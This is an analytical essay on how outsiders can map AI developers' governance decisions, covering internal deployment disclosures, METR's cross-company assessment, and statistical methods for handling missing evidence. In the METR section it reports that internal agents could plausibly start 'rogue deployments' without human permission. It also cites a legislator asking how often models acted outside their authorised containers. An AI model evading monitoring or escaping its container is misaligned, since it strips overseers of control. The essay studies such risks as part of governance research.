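A crisis sometimes leads to an inquiry, and the inquiry can expose years of ordinary decisions. The classic case, which Leveson also used, is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The best-known part is a teleconference on the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. A map based on that evening would show managers overruling engineers.

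The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident obtained a huge quantity of internal NASA documents, which later became available at the National Archives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying these documents and the investigators' interviews, and published the results in 1996 as *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She found that whenever the booster seals came back damaged from a flight, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and recorded that judgement in the formal review before the next launch. Engineers who objected to launching in January 1986 had previously recommended flying despite some damage. In 1985 NASA made the seal problem a formal constraint on launching, but a manager waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the "normalization of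 deviance".

The routine record shows different decision-makers. For years before the teleconference, many people below the top of NASA had been settling the matter in reviews and waivers that were not news at the time. Without the accident, Vaughan could hardly have reconstructed those decisions.

Such an archive is also biased, because investigators collect documents about the part that failed. The commission's documents are a much poorer guide to how NASA handled waivers for parts that worked. Few inquiries into companies publish as much. After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for OpenAI, which released only a short summary of the findings.

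Some of OpenAI's routine decisions became public because reporters wanted to know why the board had turned against Altman. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. A director asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Small procedural facts like these rarely become public. A crisis also brought out the routine details in OpenAI's account of the July 2026 incident, including alerts and missed warnings.

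### Listing the decisions that must have happened

Mapmakers can compile a rough list of decisions, including those that drew no attention, without waiting for an inquiry. They can start with facts that imply a decision. If a model is on sale, someone approved it or let it through. If a safety framework has changed, someone adopted the revision. If a system card places a model below a danger threshold, someone accepted that finding. For each item on the list, the analyst then looks for who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what the outcome was.

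For an invented developer, part of the list might look like this.

| Expected decision | Evidence that it happened | Decider | Challenge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of model 1 | The model is on sale | Chief executive, according to the system card | Searched for and not found | Approved |
| Finding that model 1 is below the cyberattack threshold | The system card reports the finding | Searched for and not found | Searched for and not found | Below the threshold |
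| Revision of the safety framework | The two published versions differ | Board, according to a company post | A former employee's public letter | Adopted |
| Release of model 2 | The company announced a cancellation | Searched for and not found | Safety researchers, according to a newspaper | Stopped |

The outcome is known in every row because decisions were listed by their outcomes. The decider and the challenge are each known in two rows. A map drawn from news stories would probably have included only the last two rows, so its readers would not have learned that nobody outside the company knows who accepted the threshold finding.

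Of the 50 release decisions, the list would include all 45 approvals, since each led to a product that anyone can see. It would also include an expected 2.5 stops, or about 5% of the list. That understates the true share of 10%, because the list still misses stops that stayed private, but it is much closer than the earlier 74%. Analysts need other evidence for decisions about models that a company never releases.

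Analysts should write the list before reading the news, so that the crises they remember from it don't shape the list, and then search equally hard for every row. If the list is too long for that, they can thoroughly search a random sample of rows. Searches for routine approvals will usually find nothing, but the number of blanks indicates how much of the company's ordinary governance is visible.

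Police logs are incomplete too, and Oliver and Myers warn that departments are selective about what they record. A list of expected decisions will tend to omit waivers, cancelled tests and anything else that leaves no public trace. It can also imply a decision that nobody consciously made, such as when a minor update goes out automatically unless someone objects. In that case, the decider column should name the person who set up the default, if that person can be identified.

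### Asking companies to publish the record

The blanks would be easier to fill if developers kept a public register of their decisions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper from October, propose one. For every consequential decision, the developer would record five things before acting:

- who supplied the evidence
- who challenged the decision, and what they said
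- who decided
- whether anyone could still stop or undo it
- what happened afterwards (the one entry that has to wait)

An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary showing that the record exists, who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential, so that a junior employee could object without being punished. A company could withhold details if it stated why and for how long, but it could not withhold the existence of the record.

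Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how many decisions were recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed after a challenge and how many were stopped. They consider the number changed after a challenge the most informative and warn against treating the number of stops as a score. Frequent stops may reflect vigilant supervision or poor control earlier on, which lets too many bad proposals reach the final review.

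Two hypothetical developers each record 50 decisions. At the first, staff challenge 20, and the company changes 12 of those and stops one. At the second, staff challenge six, and the company changes none and stops five. The second looks five times as strict if a reader counts only stops. But the first developer's 12 changes suggest that its staff can correct a plan before it becomes a crisis, while at the second an objection seems either to stop a release or to achieve nothing. A developer with no stops could be either very well run or unable to stop a release, and the number of changes would help a reader judge which.

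The count of changes also has weaknesses. A company could encourage trivial objections and grant them, or log a challenge after the decision to make it look as if dissent had mattered. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the second danger, and expect companies to game any published number that matters. They also recognise that naming individuals can make people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The group bases its case for the design on governance theory and on analogies with banking, aviation and medicine, and says that the theory doesn't establish that the design would work.

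For a mapmaker, the register's main benefit would be that approvals and stops became public at the same rate, but only for the decisions a company chooses to enter. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and they want the record to include earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A company that defined "consequential" narrowly could publish a complete record of its releases and nothing about its waivers. An analyst could catch some of these omissions by comparing the register with an independent list of releases, framework revisions and threshold findings. If the register has only 14 of 20 items on that list, it is incomplete even for decisions that outsiders can see, and probably more so for the rest.

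## Finding evidence on internal deployment decisions

A list of expected decisions starts from things outsiders can see, such as a product on sale. That method breaks down for a model that only the company's own staff use, because nothing on the market implies that anyone approved it. Yet such a model may write the company's code, produce training data for its successor or run experiments for hours with nobody steering it. A developer that uses a model this way has to settle four matters:

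- when staff may start using it, and after which tests
- what it can reach, such as the company's code, its computing clusters or the systems that train new models
- how people or other software monitor its work
- who can restrict it or withdraw it from use

### Why the usual signals are missing

When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it whether or not the company helps them. Customers report problems, researchers run tests, journalists write stories and competitors look for weaknesses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model that stays inside the company produces none of these signals. Outsiders learn about it only when the company chooses to disclose information, or through an occasional leak, lawsuit or accident.

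Internal use may not have a clear starting date. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can move gradually from an experiment to something staff rely on. Meanwhile, the developer keeps training it, connects it to more tools and copies it into variants for different jobs. By March the model may differ substantially from the one the company assessed in January, although no single change looked like a deployment. A committee that approves "deployments" might therefore never consider it. In that case, there would be no minutes to leak, and even a court order would uncover little.

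Published tests of a released model are also a poor guide to its internal version. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. They may also let researchers change a model's instructions or connect it to other AI systems.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the problem to grow. A company that automates its own research gains an advantage over competitors and may protect it by releasing less. Some of the most capable models might then only ever be used inside the company. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies would use such models with little scrutiny, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way.

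### Which models count

Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately drop the word "exclusively". They count any model that does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if outsiders can use it too.

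The choice of definition changes which models the map includes. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's staff relied heavily on Mythos 5, which the company had also released, and on an unreleased model it calls Model 2. The broader definition covers both models, while the exclusive one covers only Model 2. Under the exclusive definition, a model also stops counting as internally deployed on the day it is released, even if staff use it more afterward.

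The broader definition also has a gap. Kwon and Casper worry about companies using powerful models to analyse their users' private behaviour, which might not count as a privileged task. For a map, it is safest to include every use inside the company and note separately whether outsiders have access to the model, because independent tests may exist if they do.

### System cards and risk reports

Most of the specific public evidence on internal use comes from developers' own documents. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its Mythos Preview model was widely used inside the company late in the model's development. They also cite a 24-hour period of alignment testing before wide internal deployment. This detail is unusually useful because it describes a step in an internal approval procedure, but it doesn't identify who judged the results or show whether that person could have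 refused deployment. The word "wide" also suggests that a smaller group may have had the model earlier, perhaps before those tests.

OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. An analyst can tell from this disclosure what the agent worked on, but not who gave it access to a training run.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) goes further than a system card, with sections on unreleased models and on the company's review process before internal deployment. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the report that staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release Model 2. It told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory models it doesn't intend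 to release, so the two models named in news coverage are not a complete list.

Risk reports also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published this one on 14 August, but it covers only the period to 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) noted. By 5 December its account of internal models was nearly five months old. Anthropic produces these reports under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and it had changed the policy's rules on coverage dates, redaction and review since the previous report. A future report could therefore be more or less informative than this one even if the law does not change.

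The reports leave out evidence as well as models. In an earlier report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed text that might help people misuse its models, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which had read non-public material behind the February 2026 report, concluded that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its finding of very low risk (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used models.

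Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the separate body with power over the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A map should show that power as stated present and note that the trust had not used it for that report.

### Surveys, letters and staff accounts

A questionnaire can bring out facts that a company would not have volunteered. For example, OpenAI's answer to the AI Safety Index survey showed that broad internal use of a model began before outside testers had finished. The answer doesn't give a date for either event or identify who allowed the early use.

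Legislators can also ask questions, with mixed results. In August 2026 US congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July. Among other things, he asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted environment it was meant to run in. In a second letter, on 2 September, he complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed this question (Casar, 2026). This omission is more informative than most, because Anthropic certainly knew that someone wanted the number. But the company may not have had a reliable count, and it had legal reasons to be careful about giving one to a legislator.

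Staff accounts reveal disputes that official documents omit. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

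The article is good evidence that the debate exists, because many people described it and the companies did not deny it in their replies. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, while an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The article is weaker evidence of how common the fears are, since worried employees have more reason to call a reporter. It also doesn't identify anyone who can approve or end internal use at either company, and it often describes the two companies together, so an analyst can't tell which company many of the details apply to.

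### Results from models that nobody outside can use

Sometimes a company reveals an internal model by announcing what the model achieved. Mills gives the example of a mathematician at Anthropic who presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased "research" version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Accidents can also reveal internal models. The Hugging Face intrusion revealed one that OpenAI had been using only internally.

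A result of this kind proves that a capable model existed and that at least one person was allowed or able to use it. It also sets a latest possible date for the start of internal use. But a mathematician's access is weak evidence about access for the rest of the staff. Companies also announce triumphs far more readily than months of ordinary coding, so an analyst who dated internal deployment from such announcements would usually put it too late.

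The table shows how far the evidence goes for three of Anthropic's models.

| Model | Evidence of internal use | Release status | Gap between first internal use and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Wide use "during the later stages of its development" | Later available to selected organisations | Some gap, but this statement doesn't give its length |
| Model 2 | Heavy use by 15 July 2026 | No plans to release it on 14 August | At least 30 days |
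| "Research" version of Claude | Use before 24 November 2026 | Unreleased on 24 November | Still open |

The last two rows are *right-censored*, meaning the wait had not ended when the record stopped. Leaving such cases out makes the typical gap look too short. For example, a developer might have released three models after 30, 45 and 60 days of internal use, and have two more that staff have used for 100 and 200 days without a release. The average for the three released models is 45 days. The average across all five is already at least 87 days, and it will rise for as long as the other two remain unreleased.

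Estimates of technical progress change in a similar way when they include internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. With the internal models added, that pattern no longer fits, and the estimated pace rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier rate.

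### What the law makes public

Three sets of rules require developers to report on internal use, but mostly to regulators. Kwon and Casper examined the rules as they stood in January 2026.

| Rules | What the public gets | What goes to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework that covers risks from internal use, and a transparency report when a model goes to outsiders | Confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and incident reports, normally within 15 days |
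| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same | Nearly the same, with incident reports within 72 hours, plus a register of developers |
| EU code of practice | No report specifically on internal use | A high-level framework, serious-incident reports, and a detailed report on each model placed on the market |

The public can therefore read mainly the frameworks, such as the one OpenAI published in May 2026, and whatever companies choose to add, such as Anthropic's risk reports. The quarterly summaries are confidential by law, so their absence from the public record is no evidence that a company failed to write them. In the earlier formula for silence, *d* is close to zero. Both states let officials share reports with other parts of government, and some of the contents might eventually become public that way, so analysts should check for releases.

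The clause on risk assessments is the closest the two state laws come to requiring an identifiable decision. It requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews those assessments when deciding to release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". That part of the framework is the best place for an analyst to start looking for who makes the decision. But neither law defines "extensively". A company could judge that 200 engineers using a model every day are still testing it, and outsiders would have no way to learn of that judgment.

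Regulators don't necessarily see much more. The quarterly documents are summaries that omit the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state law for checking them independently. New York's register lists developers but not their internal models.

In the EU, the detailed model report must describe how a developer uses the model, including to build or evaluate other models. The report is due when the developer places the model on the market, which seems to exclude purely internal models. But Kwon and Casper think most internal models in practical use could still be covered, because an explanatory passage in the AI Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The boundaries of these provisions remain untested.

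### METR's look inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the broadest outside examination of internal deployment so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information on how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with it which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

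METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but that they could not have made them highly robust.

The pilot covered companies rather than individual releases, so it could include models without a launch date, which addresses the main weakness of system cards. Participants also had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies firmly to account, and several of the terms affect what a mapmaker can learn from it.

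Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies finished, but not whether others started. Suppose six companies started, three with sound practices and three with poor ones. If each sound company had a 90% chance of staying to the end and each poor one had a 50% chance, about four would remain, and 64% of those would be sound instead of half. The report doesn't show that any company left. If some did, the remaining companies probably make the industry look better than it is, though METR's warning about the four that stayed would still apply.

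Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. A detail such as which office approves a new use can matter a great deal to a map even if it is irrelevant to the overall risk. When a fact is anonymised, such as that "one company" lets a manager waive a review, an analyst who can't tell which of the four companies it describes should leave it off all four maps.

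METR also tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. So if the report describes no difference between two developers on some point, that is only weak evidence that they are alike.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its *Updates* page listed no second cross-company report on 23 November, and neither did its home page on 5 December. METR's autumn work dealt mostly with single companies, especially Anthropic, and the terms differed between engagements.

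| Assessment | Material | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | Internal models and non-public information | Leave silently, or redact and anonymise its own information |
| Anthropic's misalignment section, 20 October | The internal version of the August risk report | Veto or redact the review |
| Anthropic's research speed, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redact, but METR could say so |

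Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked publication of their October review, but that it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of research speed, reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

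Even the deeper access had limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study without unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analysed.

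Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. If its competitors don't do the same, outsiders will learn much more about internal deployment at Anthropic than at other labs, and this uneven disclosure will distort comparisons between them, as it does grades and fault counts.

### What developers could publish

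Charnock and colleagues set out what a developer should disclose about its internal models. Their list has four parts.

| Part | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the models differ from public ones, their scores on tests of AI research, and their share of internal computing |
| Usage | Which tasks they do, how long they run without human steering, and how many changes to the training process an expert reviews |
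| Safety measures | Which safeguards and monitoring apply, and how the developer has tested them |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, who has access, what happens after worrying behaviour, and how often the rules change |

If a company will answer only a few questions, the first to ask would be which behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models, which safeguards apply, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

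These answers would help someone mapping lab governance. But while the list covers who has access to a model, it has no question directly about who approves the model's first use or who can withdraw it. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has lasted, but gave those questions lower priority. An analyst would need those figures to fill in the table of dates. Stix and colleagues would fill more of the gap by having each company set up a board to oversee internal deployment decisions and a team to enforce the rules, and write a system card before internal use begins.

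Developers have several reasons to withhold such information. Details of computing and workflows could give away a research strategy or reveal a new model months early, and competitors might respond by speeding up their own development. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. Some answers would be embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a company under pressure to publish what it finds may examine itself less closely. In that case, a disclosure rule would raise *p* but lower *r*, and the public could end up knowing no more than before.

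They propose that companies publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors. They suggest a report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Security and trade secrets are reasonable grounds for keeping monitoring thresholds or computing budgets in the private version, but they seem much weaker grounds for withholding the name of the committee that approves internal use.

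According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it.

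The difference mattered for a governance decision because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The arrangement did work in one respect, since an outsider read the private version and told the public about the discrepancy 83 days after the report's publication.

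Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to relying on auditors. Auditing works best when claims can be checked against agreed standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that the field can't develop such standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. An auditor's private access is more useful for questions with definite answers. For example, an auditor could settle from the minutes whether a named committee approved a model before staff used it.

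### Drawing the internal part of the map

Until companies publish more, analysts should give internal deployment its own section of the map, with a separate entry for each of the four decisions a developer has to make. For a hypothetical developer in December 2026, that section might look like this.

| Matter | What the evidence shows | What the evidence applies to | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | A day of testing came before wide use | Model 3, in March | Searched for and not found |
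| Access | Staff use the models for coding and generating data | Models 3 and 4, in July | Searched for and not found |
| Monitoring | Software reviews each completed task | Company-wide, in July | Security team, according to a risk report |
| Withdrawal | Searched for and not found | No evidence yet | Searched for and not found |

Three of the four deciders are unknown, and the map should mark them as unknown. Entering the chief executive, who presumably could stop anything, would confuse the highest authority with the person who ordinarily makes the decision. The map also needs separate entries for permission to start and power to stop, since public sources may name only who can give permission, as Carlucci and colleagues found.

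Each inference needs both the date its evidence describes and the date of publication. If the start of internal use is unknown, the entry should give a limit, such as "in use by 15 July 2026". An entry about one model shouldn't carry over to the next without new evidence. For example, the 24-hour test before wide use of Mythos Preview doesn't establish that Model 2 had the same test. When a company revises its policy or adopts a new main model, the analyst should mark older entries for a fresh search.

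Release procedures are no substitute for this evidence. Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 was compatible with heavy use of it by staff. OpenAI's announcement that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra concerned only the launch, so an analyst can't infer from it that employees stopped using the model. If a company responds to safety concerns by keeping its strongest models inside, as some of the staff in Mills's account were considering, its release record will look more cautious while more of its riskiest activity happens out of public view.

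Safeguards can also differ between customers and people working for the company. In May 2025 Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web, citing the August 2026 risk report, reported that those filters did not run on contractors' 133 million conversations with the models until April 2026. A map showing the same protection for contractors and customers would have been wrong for about eleven months, and nobody outside the company could have corrected it from the release documents.

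## Stating how uncertain the map is

Readers of a map with many blanks will still want a summary, such as how many of ten basic controls each developer has. Any single number depends on an assumption about the blanks, which readers usually can't see. An analyst can make the assumptions visible by starting with bounds, the lowest and highest values the number could take given what is known and missing, and then narrowing them one stated assumption at a time.

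### Three developers and ten controls

Suppose an analyst checks three invented developers for the same ten yes-or-no controls. A control counts as known if the evidence shows that it is present or absent. All other entries on the map, including disputed ones, count as unknown.

| Developer | Present | Absent | Unknown | Score if unknowns count as zero | Share of known controls present | Bounds |
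|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 75% | 6–8 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 100% | 4–10 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 50% | 1–9 |

The developers rank A, B, C if unknown controls count as zero, but B, A, C if unknown controls are excluded. The economist Charles Manski calls such results "dueling certitudes", meaning contradictory predictions that follow from different assumptions.

Using only the known controls assumes that a developer's unknown controls resemble them. Under that assumption, B has all six of the controls it hasn't mentioned. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that it is rarely credible unless the data come from an ideal randomised experiment. Here, it would mean that a developer is as willing to publish its gaps as its strengths.

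Manski's bounds require no assumptions about the missing cases. The lowest possible share of controls present is the share known to be present, and the highest is that share plus the share unknown. The range is therefore as wide as the share unknown, which is 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.8 for C. All three ranges overlap, so they don't establish a ranking. For example, C could have nine controls while A has six.

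*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the method, points out that only a better type of data can narrow such bounds without further assumptions. The middle of the range is no more likely than the ends. Using the midpoints (7, 7 and 5) would implicitly assume that half of each developer's unknown controls exist.

The bounds account only for missing information. They assume the known entries are true, so if one of A's six controls exists only on paper, A's range should start at 5. They also count a power to halt deployment the same as a minor reporting duty. An analyst could weight the controls by importance, but would have to justify the weights. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because estimating severity and likelihood from public evidence alone would give a false impression of precision.

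### Adding one assumption at a time

Manski's *Law of Decreasing Credibility* holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. An analyst should therefore add only the weakest assumption needed to answer the reader's question. For example, the analyst could assume that each unknown control has at most a 0.5 probability of being present. The expected number of controls, meaning the average across many developers with the same evidence, is then 6–7 for A, 4–7 for B and 1–5 for C. A now ranks above C, but B could still rank first, second or third.

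This ranking is by expected number of controls, so C could still have more than A. If A has neither of its unknown controls and each of C's eight unknown controls has an independent 50% chance of existing, there is about a 14% chance that C has more than A. If all eight instead depend on whether one office exists, the chance is 50%.

Readers can judge the assumption better if the analyst varies the cap.

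| Highest probability for each unknown control | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6–6.6 | 4–5.8 | 1–3.4 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 6–7 | 4–7 | 1–5 | A above C, B open |
| 0.7 | 6–7.4 | 4–8.2 | 1–6.6 | None |

A stays above C for any cap below 0.625. Publishing that threshold lets a reader who disagrees with 0.5 see whether the disagreement matters.

Capping a control's probability at 0.5 requires evidence about how much developers normally disclose. In the earlier example of a halt power with a starting probability of 0.6, silence lowers the probability to 0.5 or below only if a developer with the power had at least a one-in-three chance of publishing it where the analyst would find it. The same reasoning can't justify a cap for controls that nobody has searched for.

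The cap can be too low for controls that the law requires. For example, California requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and a developer that publishes nothing about these summaries probably still writes them. Suppose two of C's eight unknown controls are required by law, each with a probability of up to 0.95. C's upper limit then rises from 5 to 5.9, still just below A's lower limit of 6. With three such controls, it rises to 6.35, and A's lead is no longer certain.

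Later discoveries can also cast doubt on the cap. One example would be if records eventually showed that eight of ten unknown controls existed. If the cap were correct, the controls were independent, and the records were a fair sample, a result that high would occur at most 5.5% of the time.

An analyst may also have grounds for a minimum. If similar companies nearly always have some of the controls, each unknown might have a probability of at least 0.2. With the cap of 0.5, the ranges are then 6.4–7 for A, 5.2–7 for B and 2.6–5 for C, so B's whole range is above C's.

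A reliable second source can narrow a range without any assumption about probabilities. Suppose an auditor confirms that B has at least five of the ten controls, and a leaked plan lists three as still to be built. The first source gives a range of 5–10 and the second 0–7, so B must have between 5 and 7. If two sources give ranges that do not overlap, at least one is wrong or they describe different dates.

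### Estimating events that nobody reported

Bounds work for a fixed list of ten controls, but the number of incidents has no fixed maximum. An analyst who finds 21 incidents knows that at least 21 occurred, but not how many more did. If two sources recorded incidents separately, the overlap between them can help estimate the total.

Suppose the press reported 12 incidents and companies disclosed 15, with 6 on both lists. The press reported 6 of the 15 that companies disclosed, or 40%. If it also reported 40% of all incidents, there were 30 in total. The two lists contain 21 different incidents, so 9 would be on neither.

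*On the Population Size Estimation from Dual-record System* (2015) gives the general formula, which wildlife researchers use to count animals and statisticians use to check how many people a census missed:

total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) / number on both

The number on neither list is the number only on the first times the number only on the second, divided by the number on both. Here that is 6 × 9 / 6, or 9.

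*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on deaths in the Gaza conflict, sets out the formula's assumptions. Both lists must cover the same unchanging population. Every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and that chance can't be zero. Appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other, and the analyst must match the cases correctly. With lists this short, a single matching error matters. Counting one shared incident as two lowers the overlap to 5 and raises the estimate to 36.

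Press reports and company disclosures are seldom independent. Reporters write stories from company announcements, and companies confirm incidents after reporters ask about them, as Google did in September 2026. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) lists such communication between sources as one cause of dependence. This communication increases the overlap between the lists and lowers the estimated total. Suppose three of the six shared incidents reached the press only because reporters copied company disclosures. Without copying, the press list would have had 9 incidents, 3 of them shared, and the estimated total would have been 9 × 15 / 3, or 45. Copying reduced the estimated number of unseen incidents from 24 to 9.

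An analyst can rerun the calculation without press stories that merely followed an announcement. This may correct too much, because reporters might have found some of those incidents anyway. Publishing both results, 30 and 45, shows how much the calculation depends on whether they would have.

The lists can also overlap too much without any copying, because severe incidents are hard for companies to hide and attractive to reporters. Suppose there were 8 severe incidents and 60 minor ones. The press reported 6 of each, while companies disclosed 7 severe and 8 minor ones. If the sources worked independently within each group, about 6 incidents would appear on both lists. The analyst would again have lists of 12 and 15 and an estimate of 30, when the true total was 68. Estimating severe and minor incidents separately would avoid this error, although with so few cases each estimate would be unstable.

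*On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that positive dependence, in which cases on one list are more likely to be on the other, is common in public health and population data and makes the estimate too low. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) describes negative dependence, in which cases on one list are less likely to be on the other. If editors ignore incidents that a company has already announced, for example, the lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. For AI companies, copying and the tendency of both lists to include dramatic events seem to outweigh this effect, so the estimate of 30 is more likely too low than too high.

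This kind of adjustment cannot reveal events that neither source could record. If managers also waived 100 safety checks in conversation and nobody wrote this down or told a reporter, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 30. An analyst should therefore describe the 30 as an estimate of incidents that could have reached both lists.

### A second coder and fewer sources

Before relying on any range, a mapmaker can ask a second analyst to code the same documents without seeing the first analyst's entries. Disagreements can then widen the ranges. Suppose the second analyst thinks the wording behind one of A's six controls is too vague to count. If the two can't agree, the control becomes unknown, and A's expected range under the 0.5 cap changes from 6–7 to 5–6.5. C's range still ends at 5, so this one dispute removes A's clear lead over C.

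Agreement between coders is weaker evidence, since both may misread the same sentence or lack the same document. Two coders who start from the same language model's suggestions could also agree because of the model. Carlucci and colleagues, who used a language model to help analyse their sources and checked its output by hand, warned that such help can skew what an analysis considers.

The mapmaker can also remove one type of source at a time and recalculate the ranges. The types could be company documents, enacted law, operational research and outside disclosures, as in the study by Carlucci and colleagues. Survey answers should be tested separately, as they should be in governance grades. If three of A's six controls appear only in its survey answers, removing those answers changes its expected range from 6–7 to 3–5.5. That range overlaps with C's, so readers should know that A's lead depends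 on its unverified description of itself.

### Old blanks and the OpenAI trial

Records that become public years later can occasionally show what an earlier map missed. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board, a safety panel it ran jointly with OpenAI. The board reviewed models above certain capability thresholds before their first release, and Microsoft said the board had reviewed several, including GPT-4. An analyst working from that paper would have marked the review as "stated present" and any exceptions to it as "searched for and not found."

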